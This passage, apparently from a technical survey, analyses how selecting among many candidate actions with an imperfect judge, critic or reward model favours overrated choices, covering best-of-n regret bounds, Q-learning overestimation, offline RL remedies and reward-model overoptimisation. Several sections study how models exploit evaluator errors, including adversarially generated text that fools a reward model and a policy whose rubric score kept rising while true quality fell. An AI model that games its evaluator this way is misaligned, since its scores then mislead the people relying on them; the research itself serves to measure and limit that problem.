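| Proposals $n$ | Pool contains the flaw | Agent's edit works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
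| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Success peaks at six proposals. With 100, selection does more harm than good, even though the evaluator scores 99% of edits correctly. Real evaluators rarely give one flaw the top score every time, and measured declines are usually gentler. In Yu and colleagues' tests on school-level maths, accuracy dropped from 79.3% with the best number of candidates to 71.5% with 512.

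Small pools of proposals don't fully protect an agent that selects at every step. Suppose an attempt takes 40 steps and 160 proposals, as in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. If 1% of the proposals at each step were flawed but overrated, the agent would act on at least one of them in about 80% of attempts. Choosing one proposal at random per step would lower that to about 33%.

Huang and colleagues give a general bound on this kind of damage. An action can win only if it is among the $n$ proposals, so best-of-n takes it at most $n$ times as often as the base model proposes it. If the evaluator's mean squared error over the base model's proposals is $\varepsilon^2$, its mean squared error over the winners is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$. For qualities between 0 and 1, their result is, up to a constant factor and for large enough $n$,

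$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Regret here is the shortfall against a good comparison policy, not against the best candidate in the pool. The number $C$ measures coverage and is larger when the base model seldom proposes the comparison policy's actions. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good action, while the second term grows because the pool includes more of the rare actions on which the evaluator is less accurate.

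The second term is an upper limit, and many evaluators do better, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any $n$ of more than a few, there are cases in which regret is about that large. In these cases, the errors fall on responses that the base model seldom gives. A short calculation suggests that, for a fixed mean squared error, the average loss is largest if the whole error lies on an action that appears in about $1.26/n$ of the samples. Rarer actions seldom enter the pool, and the error on more common actions must be smaller to give the same $\varepsilon^2$. With 10 candidates, the most harmful flaw occurs in about one sample in eight, and testers would soon notice it. With 500 candidates, it occurs in about one in 400, so a tester who labels 200 random samples has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

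The same concern arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of past data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *GEM* that when there are more candidate actions, the one the critic rates highest is more likely to be one that it overrates and that the data barely cover.

### How accurate evaluators are on unfamiliar text

An early direct measurement comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model trained largely on English and had it choose the better of two summaries. To make the text less familiar, they translated it into French, Spanish and German:

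| Text to summarise | Summaries | Correct choices | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right. Unfamiliar summaries did more harm than unfamiliar source texts, which is a problem for best-of-n because its candidates differ only in the response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites later work in which some reward models lost up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different language model. But it also describes models trained to grade the steps of easy problems that generalised well to harder ones, improving results by 8 to 10% over a plain majority vote.

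LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words, gradually increasing the number of changes. With few changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With many changes, its confidence collapsed too, and its calibration became better than on normal text. The most misleading text was therefore only slightly unfamiliar. An edit that looks almost like a standard repair might fool an evaluator more than gibberish would. However, random words are an artificial kind of unfamiliarity, and LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels may no longer be right for heavily garbled summaries.

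These tests show that the evaluator makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text. Because they compared two summaries altered in the same way, they don't show whether it would score an unfamiliar summary too high or too low against a familiar one. Hong and colleagues likewise tested how well a reward model ranked responses from four language models absent from its training data. Its rankings' agreement with those of a trusted reference model was roughly 0.1 lower than on new prompts answered by familiar models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This drop is modest for a change of model alone, and is consistent with the successful transfers between models that Zou and colleagues and Zainullina and colleagues found with agents.

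Reward models can badly overrate unfamiliar text, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained two reward models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. A much larger reward model served as the standard of true quality. On ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05). They then trained a language model to write responses that the first reward model rated highly and the second rated poorly. On these, the correlation was −0.70. The first model gave similar scores to both sets, so among unfamiliar responses with similar scores, those that caused more disagreement were usually worse. Bukharin and colleagues searched for such text deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often best-of-n would encounter it.

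Training can produce a similar gap between score and quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learned to answer medical questions by raising its score on a rubric, or grading checklist. A more trusted measure of its answers to questions unlike those in training rose until about step 240 and then fell, while its rubric score kept rising to 72%. Unlike sampling from a fixed model, though, training lets a model adapt to the evaluator's weaknesses.

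Distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to error. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares several language models trained on human preferences with different settings. Settings that produced responses closer to the reward model's training data also produced more disagreement among a group of reward models, and ranking the settings by closeness gave the same order as ranking them by disagreement. The proposed explanation is that the language models closest to the data wrote very similar responses, in a narrow region where the reward models happened to disagree. The distance measure may also have contributed, because it compared each response with the average of the training examples, and a response can be close to that average but unlike any single example. Disagreement is also not the same as error, since several reward models can make the same mistake.

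### When the unfamiliar action is the better one

An unfamiliar action may also score highly because it is good, as a clever repair that no one had thought of would be. If the true qualities in the two-edit example are swapped, the unfamiliar edit has quality 0.6 and wins 65% of the time. When it wins, the agent has chosen the better edit, but its score is still too high by 0.28. Regret remains 0.07, but it now comes from the 35% of cases in which the agent chooses the worse edit.

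An agent that refused all unfamiliar edits would have a regret of 0 in the original example and 0.20 in this one. Picking by the raw score gives a regret of 0.07 in both. If these are the only two possible cases, refusing is better only when the unfamiliar edit is better less than 35% of the time. Even a very noisy score contains some information, which a ban ignores. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise methods that keep the selected responses close to the base model's usual output, arguing that they penalise all unfamiliar responses equally and so reject some that are slightly unusual but better.

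How often unfamiliar actions are better depends on the task. Originality helps little on a maths problem with one right answer and a fixed format. In a hard debugging task, the usual repairs may already have failed, so a working repair may have to be unusual. An evaluator trained on routine fixes has the least training data on these cases.

Rare actions cause no special trouble if they are familiar to the evaluator, as the clumsy commands of weak models are to Zou and colleagues' evaluator. In the first table, lowering the unfamiliar edit's error to 0.10 cut its chance of winning to 8%. A larger pool will contain more clumsy commands, but they will mostly lose.

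Common actions can be badly overrated too. Suppose 40% of a model's proposed edits catch an exception and return nothing, and the evaluator rates them highly because they look careful. A pool of five will contain at least one such edit 92% of the time, so a handful of candidates is enough to do almost all the damage, and drawing 100 adds little. Checking a few dozen samples is an easy way to find such a flaw, but disagreement between reward models may not reveal it. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment, disagreement carried almost no information about the quality of ordinary responses.

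Finally, an evaluator may be biased against novelty. Suppose it lowers the score of every unfamiliar edit by 0.5 on average, with the same spread of errors as before. In the original example, the unfamiliar edit then wins only 8% of the time. When it does win, its score is still 0.40 too high, because only an unusually large positive error can overcome the penalty. If the unfamiliar edit is actually better, the agent now misses it 72% of the time, and regret doubles from 0.07 to 0.14. This loss would not show up in a log of the winners' scores and outcomes, so someone would have to run some of the rejected edits to find it.

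## Overestimation in offline reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, the agent's choices did not affect the evaluator's errors. But many critics in reinforcement learning learn from labels that include their own highest scores, so one inflated score can raise the scores of earlier actions, even if the agent never chooses badly at the point where the error began.

### How a high score becomes a training label

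Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, trains a critic on records of single steps. Each record contains a situation $h$, the action $a$ that the agent took, the reward $r$ that followed and the next situation $h'$. The algorithm looks up the critic's current scores for every action available in $h'$, takes the highest, multiplies it by the discount factor $\gamma$ and adds $r$. The result $y$ is the label, or training target, for action $a$. The algorithm then moves the old score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the label:

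$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a'), \qquad Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(h,a)\,].$$

For instance, if the old score is 0.50, the label is 0.62 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new score is 0.512.

The critic defined earlier predicts the reward if the agent carries on in its usual way. Q-learning instead estimates the reward if the agent always takes the best action from then on, so it labels each action using the highest score among the next actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive this maximum by substituting the rule of always taking the best action into the critic's definition. The highest score would be correct if all the scores were exact. Because they contain errors, it is too high on average, and the excess becomes part of the label for the previous action.

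Suppose an agent passes through situations A, B and C and then finishes. In each situation it has five actions, all of which lead to the next situation, and it has a 50% chance of success whatever it does. Success pays 1, and $\gamma = 1$. The critic fits every label with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.10. At C, the labels are actual outcomes, so they average 0.50. The highest of the five scores there averages 0.62, as in the example of five equally good edits. That score is the label for every action at B, where the critic adds new errors and Q-learning again takes the highest score:

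| Situation | Average label | Average highest score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Adding two more situations before A would raise the highest score to 1.08, more than the agent can earn. Discounting slows the growth, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, the inflation after 40 steps is still 33 times that of a single choice. If the labels used the average of the five scores instead of the highest, the errors would tend to cancel, and the labels would stay at 0.50 on average.

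The agent can't choose badly within this chain, because all five actions are equally good. But suppose it could avoid the chain by taking a safe route with a 60% chance of success. The critic's label for entering the chain averages 0.85, so the agent would enter it about 91% of the time. If the critic had learned from true outcomes, with errors of the same size, the agent would enter it only 24% of the time. The inflation therefore causes regret several steps before C, even though it caused none at C, and it biases the agent towards routes that offer many later choices with uncertain scores.

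Real critics' errors are seldom independent from one situation to the next, so the growth is less regular than in the table. It can also be temporary, because Q-learning eventually converges to the correct values under standard conditions if the critic stores a separate number for every situation and action and the agent keeps trying all of them. But critics for larger problems have to generalise from limited data, and their errors may persist. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that biases compound over several steps because the labels come from estimates instead of observed results.

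### Selecting with one critic and scoring with another

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified systematic overestimation as a main reason why Q-learning often failed when researchers combined it with neural networks and similar models. They derived conditions under which overestimation should make learning fail, and their experiments supported the theory.

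Seventeen years later, van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two critics and using one to select the next action and the other to score it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(h', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(h',a')\big).$$

The critics learn from different records and regularly swap roles. As long as their errors are independent, $Q_2$ will not systematically overrate an action chosen because $Q_1$ overrates it. In the chain above, the labels would average 0.50 in every situation.

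The method can also produce labels that are too low. In the earlier example, where a familiar edit is worth 0.6 and an unfamiliar one 0.4, a second, independent critic would give the selected edit 0.53 on average, which matches its average true value. But Q-learning needs the value of the best edit, which is 0.60. The shortfall of 0.07 equals the regret, because it arises when the first critic selects the worse edit. Van Hasselt showed that such underestimation can occur and proved that the new algorithm converges to the best policy.

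Double DQN, a 2016 version of Double Q-learning for deep neural networks, uses an older copy of the critic as the second critic. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) points out that Double DQN therefore trains one critic, whereas the original method trains two. A recent copy is likely to share many of the critic's errors, which weakens the protection against overestimation.

TD3 (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) trains two critics and uses the lower of their scores in the label. If one critic selects among the five equal actions in the chain and the other's errors are independent, the label averages 0.49. If both critics make identical errors, the lower score is as inflated as a single critic's score would be. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) adds that taking the minimum also penalises actions with uncertain scores, because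 the two critics are more likely to disagree about them.

### Learning from data that never change

These methods were developed mainly for agents that keep gathering experience. Such an agent tends to try actions that its critic overrates, and when the result is worse than predicted, training lowers the critic's score for that action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, so if the critic overrates an action missing from them, there is no result to correct the error.

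Fujimoto and colleagues call such errors extrapolation errors. They can arise because the data contain no similar action, because a few records misrepresent an action's random consequences, or because training gives most weight to actions that the new agent seldom takes. These errors can be negative or positive, but taking the maximum estimate favours the positive ones.

Such errors don't require noisy data. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a case with two situations, X and Y, and two actions, "go" and "return". Going from X to Y gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The data come from an ideal agent that repeatedly goes from X to Y and returns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a critic that estimates an action's score from records of the same action learns a score of 5.3 for "go" and 4.7 for "return". These scores are correct for "go" at X and "return" at Y, the only combinations in the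 data. But the critic uses the same scores in both situations, so the agent also chooses "go" at Y, where it gets no reward.

To test how much this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its actions are continuous motor commands, so an algorithm can't list them all and take the highest score. They used DDPG, which trains a second network, called an actor, to output commands that the critic scores highly. New DDPG agents learned from three sources of data without controlling the robot themselves:

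- **Final buffer:** An earlier agent had trained for a million steps with large random changes to its commands, so its data covered a wide variety of actions.
- **Concurrent:** One agent controlled the robot for a million steps with smaller random changes, while a second agent learned from exactly the same records at the same time.
- **Imitation:** A fully trained agent had supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

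The offline agent performed much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. They differed in their starting networks and in which one controlled the robot, yet their performance differed greatly in every trial. The controlling agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the offline agent's diverged. With expert data, the offline agent soon began to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken, and it failed to learn the task.

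Offline training doesn't always fail. DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour on two small problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Random actions cover most of what can happen in such small problems, but rarely do so for a robot that has to learn to hop. Failures also occur with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compares methods on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. When the data came from a single policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy.

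### Ranking n sampled actions with a critic

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, BCQ, resembles best-of-n. A generative model learns to imitate the actions in the data and proposes $n$ actions in each situation. A second network adjusts each one slightly, and the critic picks the one with the highest score. The same procedure produces the training labels, with most weight on the lower of two critics' scores. With one proposal and no adjustment, the agent imitates the data. As $n$ and the permitted adjustment grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning.

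BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that had collected the data in all the main tests, although plain imitation did best on expert data. When the researchers let BCQ's second network make larger adjustments to actions on the expert data, performance fell and the critic's values became less stable. Training the agent to choose actions on which 4 or 10 critics agreed stabilised the value estimates, but didn't keep the agent to the expert's actions.

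Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjustment and studied the effect of $n$ directly. Their label is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i \le n} Q(h', a'_i), \qquad a'_1, \dots, a'_n \text{ drawn from the imitation model.}$$

With $n = 1$, the critic learns the value of imitating the data. As $n$ grows without limit, it learns the value of the best policy that uses only actions the imitation model might propose. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that a larger $n$ never gives a worse policy if the critic's values are exact.

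They then tried seven values of $n$, from 5 to 400, on simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of fixed datasets. In one group of tests, performance improved as $n$ grew, as the theory predicts. On data that mixed the behaviour of half-trained and fully trained agents, small values of $n$ did well and larger ones tended to do worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that inaccurate scores may explain the decline, since a very large $n$ makes the imitation model more likely to produce an action unlike those in the data. Results in a third group of tests were erratic.

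Most of the benefit often came from a few candidates. Choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised the return of one simulated robot from 0 to about 2,000. The best number of candidates was 8 on two tasks in a simulated kitchen, but 50 and 100 on two simple mazes. The choice of imitation model mattered as much as the number of candidates. With a different type of model, results were much worse and never improved steadily as candidates were added, even though the two models performed almost identically without a critic. The quality of a model's typical proposals therefore didn't predict how well it would perform when a critic chose among them.

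In EMaQ, $n$ changed both the training labels and the final choice, so a decline at large $n$ could come from a worse critic, from more best-of-$n$ selection at the end, or from both. In *GEM*, Wang and colleagues trained the critics first and then varied only the number of candidates the critics ranked. They expect large candidate sets to produce winners that are overrated and poorly supported by the data, so their selection rule subtracts a penalty when several critics disagree and adds a bonus for actions that are common in the data.

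With both safeguards, average scores on two groups of tasks rose as the number of candidates increased to 1,024, then levelled off. Wang and colleagues also removed one safeguard at a time while keeping 1,024 candidates. Without the bonus for common actions, the agent more often selected actions that were rarer in the data than the other candidates. Without the penalty for disagreement, scores could fall even when rare actions showed no similar increase. These results support the paper's explanation of what goes wrong in large candidate sets. They don't show how quickly selection without the safeguards gets worse as $n$ grows, because the main comparison of set sizes kept both.

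### Training the critic without a maximum

Another remedy is to keep the maximum out of the labels. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) train a critic to score each action on the assumption that the agent will then act like the one that collected the data. They use this critic only once to choose better actions. This one-step method still selects actions by score, but it doesn't use the selected scores as labels.

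One version draws several actions from an imitation model and takes the one the critic scores highest, which is best-of-n. On D4RL's scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, this raised the score from 42.1 with plain imitation to 52.6 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and from 49.8 to 69.7 for Hopper, both with data from half-trained agents. A single round of selection with an imperfect critic can therefore improve performance substantially.

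Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared their approach with two that repeatedly evaluate and improve the policy on the same data. The multi-step version completes each round of training before starting the next, while the iterative version alternates between tiny updates. All three limited how far the new policy could move from the data, and each result is an average over ten training runs:

| Robot and source of data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
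|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained agent | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, half-trained agent | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert agents | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

They explain the failures of repeated improvement by treating the critic's errors as false rewards. Each new policy moves towards actions that the critic overrates. The next critic learns from the same data and makes similar errors, so the policy moves further in the same direction. In a small grid world, they gave one square a reward of 1 and many others noisy rewards averaging −0.5. By chance, the data made a few bad squares look good, and repeated improvement spread their inflated values to neighbouring squares.

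Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a control experiment that separates this selection effect from ordinary inaccuracy. As the iterative method trained, they compared its critic's scores with the results of running the policy. They also trained new critics on separate data to score the same policies. The original critic's scores became inflated. The new critics became less accurate as the policies moved away from the data, but they showed no such bias towards overestimation. Their errors had not influenced the choice of policies, so the policies had no tendency to favour actions that the new critics overrated.

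Repeated improvement does have an advantage when the data cover many actions but come from a poor policy. With random data, a critic that predicts the results of continued random behaviour gives little idea of what a competent agent could achieve. The last row of the table shows how much worse the one-step method did on HalfCheetah as a result. But adding surprisingly little data from the half-trained agent was enough for the one-step method to overtake the iterative one.

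*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts implicit Q-learning as a one-step method, although the method's critic also learns to improve on the behaviour in the data. The critic learns only from recorded actions, so its training labels never depend on the score of an action outside the data. GEM's critics learn in a similar way.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) gives newer evidence about how much the labels matter. It tests TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that penalises actions for differing from the data, on nine D4RL datasets. The average score was 66.6 with strong penalties, 41.9 with moderate ones and 19.3 with weak ones. TD3+BC already uses the lower of two critics' scores, but this wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

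Choi and colleagues also trained chains of four actors, in which the first stays close to the data and each later one stays close to its predecessor. The critic's labels use actions from the first actor, while the last actor controls the robot. At the same three settings, these chains averaged 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. With moderate penalties, the chain beat TD3+BC by 38 points. The last actor scored about 9 points higher than the first, so the first actor accounted for about three quarters of that advantage. Several steps of improvement can therefore help offline, but most of the gain over TD3+BC probably came from keeping the actions in the labels close to the data. Choi and colleagues confirmed that the first actor stayed closer to the data than TD3+BC's actor did, but they didn't establish that the chain's critic was more accurate.

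### What carries over to a judge that ranks actions once

When an LLM judge ranks several proposed actions, selection still favours those it overrates. The extrapolation problem also applies, since a judge may have to score an action unlike anything in its training data. The work on BCQ, EMaQ and GEM is relevant for both reasons, because each uses an imperfect evaluator to rank samples from a model. It also suggests that the best number of candidates, $n$, depends on the evaluator and on how often the model makes unusual proposals, so an $n$ that works well for one agent may not suit another.

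If a judge's scores are never used to train it, its errors can't feed back through the labels. In the chain of three situations, a judge with errors of the same size would give its winner 0.62 on average at each of A, B and C. The average wouldn't build up to 0.85, because the judge's scores at A don't depend on its scores at B and C. So the diverging values in the BCQ experiments are a poor guide to how much a fixed judge will overrate its winners.

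Whether an evaluator's overestimates feed back into its training depends on how it gets its labels, not on whether it scores motor commands or text. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions labeled by their final answers, so its scores did not affect its labels. If developers trained a coding agent's critic with Q-learning, its scores could be inflated before the agent used them to rank any edits. Fine-tuning a judge on labels based on its own earlier scores could also create this feedback.

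A fixed judge's errors can also accumulate in a different way when it selects every step. As Ghasemipour and colleagues point out, an unusual action may lead to a situation that the data don't cover, where the next scores are less reliable. For example, if a coding agent replaces a library because the judge overrated that edit, the judge must then score changes to an unfamiliar program. This can't happen when a judge chooses among finished runs, because the agent takes no further actions.

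## Best-of-n sampling with reward models

A fixed reward model's errors can't feed back into its training labels, but having it choose from a larger pool of responses can still lead to a worse choice. Measuring this directly would require people to grade the chosen responses for every pool size and every reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided that expense by using a large reward model's scores in place of human grades.

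### The rise and fall of the gold score

The stand-in, or "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its score counted as true quality. Gao and his co-authors used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose the best of $n$ responses, and they looked up the gold score of its choice. As selection became stronger, the chosen responses' proxy scores kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and later fell, a decline called overoptimisation.

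To compare pool sizes, they measured how far selection moves the agent's behaviour from that of the base model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the responses the agent ends up giving, the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. For best-of-n it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula follows from ranking each response by the fraction $u$ of the base model's responses that score below it. Taking the best of $n$ makes a response of rank $u$ $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as it is under the base model. The KL is the average of this factor's logarithm, $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$, over the selected responses. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ over those responses, the KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If no scores tie, this depends only on $n$, so the KL is the same whether the evaluator is excellent or useless.

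With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gain in gold score closely followed the curve

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates $n$ | KL | Gain in gold score |
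|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The decline is gradual because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In this example, drawing ten times too many candidates wastes a lot of compute but loses only about 5% of the gain.

Gao and his co-authors chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its prediction with 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data. Larger proxies did better, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with proxy size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger base model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

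The decline also implies that the proxy's errors either weren't normally distributed or depended on the kind of response. If they were normal and independent of quality, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, as in the Gaussian model earlier. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the gold and proxy models had the same architecture and could both miss flaws that a person would notice.

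### How much selection the training data can support

The 2022 experiments produced no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model, in which the true qualities of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone has compared $M$ pairs of them, and each response has a chance $p$ of being relevant to a new prompt. If the KL from the base model is at most $K$, then

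$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so an agent can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The earlier bound on the highest of several normal draws then gives the formula. The limit from KL works in a similar way, since the KL of best-of-n is close to $\ln n$. For four candidates, the KL limit on the gain is $1.13\sigma$, and a perfect evaluator would gain $1.03\sigma$.

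Aouad and colleagues also constructed sets of comparisons that come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when $K$ and $M$ are large. The theory therefore implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $pM$. Drawing many more candidates than that mostly adds a risk of overoptimisation. However, the theory doesn't give developers a specific $n$, because $p$ is unknown.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had each proxy choose from up to 8,192 candidates per prompt on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

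For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. But a curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and the tests could not distinguish it from the predicted curve. For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels had no noise. The fit remained good with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones. The results are therefore strong evidence that the peak gain grows very slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence for the square root.

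If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the larger ones covered more prompts. The experiment therefore can't show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would have helped as much.

The law describes the height of the peak but doesn't predict a decline after it. In the theory, an ideal proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so responses it has no information about get an average score. The gain from selecting with this proxy would level off as $n$ grew. A trained reward model can give such responses any score, including the highest.

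### When average quality is the standard

Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret from selecting by such scores has one part that falls as $n$ grows and another, $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, that rises. Here $\varepsilon$ is the evaluator's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rising part is 0.2 for 4 candidates and 1.0 for 100. When qualities lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1.0, so at 100 candidates the bound no longer guarantees anything.

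In the cases mentioned earlier where best-of-n loses this much, the cause is rare responses that the evaluator badly overrates. An evaluator has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 if it overrates a quarter of all responses by 0.2 and scores the rest perfectly, or if it overrates only 1% of them, but by a full point. A pool of 4 contains an overrated response 68% of the time in the first case, and a pool of 100 contains one 63% of the time in the second. For the same root-mean-square error, a larger pool therefore exposes the agent to rarer and more serious mistakes.

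Huang and colleagues also compare best-of-n with what any method could achieve using the same base model and scores. Even with the best $n$, its worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the unavoidable regret shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an evaluator with a tenth of the error would cut the first by a factor of 4.6 and the second by a factor of 10. Best-of-n falls short because $n$ must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid selecting overrated ones. They propose a cautious selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that handles these two requirements separately.

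Best-of-n does much better when the comparison policy never makes any response more than $C_\infty$ times as likely as the base model does. The falling part of the bound then shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-n/C_\infty}$, so a modest pool is enough and the best $n$ gives close to the lowest possible regret. Tasks with right and wrong answers satisfy this condition. If the base model is right 25% of the time, a policy that gives only its right answers makes each of them four times as likely, so $C_\infty = 4$.

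Experiments on such tasks were correspondingly kinder to best-of-n than the general bound is. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer questions and let each of four reward models choose among 8,192 candidates. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy over the base model:

| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced maths (MATH) |
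|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the smallest reward model left the agent worse off than no selection, and its result on MMLU barely exceeds the margin of error. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the growing part of the bound would be about 9 at this pool size, far more than any possible loss. The better reward models' errors evidently weren't concentrated on rare responses in the most harmful way. The table doesn't show whether a smaller pool would have done better still.

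### When the win-rate is the standard

Sriraman and Block (2026) partially defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arguing that average quality is often the wrong standard. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and developers also tend to judge results on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, by comparing them. If nobody ever observes quality as a number, it isn't clear what its average means.

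They therefore measure a policy by its win-rate, the chance that its response is better than a random response from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the evaluator by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is roughly how often it ranks two random responses from the base model differently from the true ranking. Doubling every score changes neither these metrics nor the response that best-of-n chooses, but it would change Huang and colleagues' squared error.

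By these standards, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) \;+\; \text{coverage shortfall}.$$

The coverage shortfall is the part of the comparison policy's behaviour that a pool of $n$ responses can't reproduce because the base model generates the relevant responses too rarely. It shrinks as $n$ grows. Sriraman and Block prove that, when $n$ is well chosen, no method with access only to samples and scores can in general improve on best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor.

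The two results are compatible because the cases that are hard for average quality are mostly not hard for win-rate. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worth 100 points and the others about 1. Always finding the rare response would make average quality nearly 100 times higher. But a policy that always gives one of the best 1% of the other responses wins about 99% of its comparisons. Missing the rare response lowers its win-rate by at most about one percentage point.

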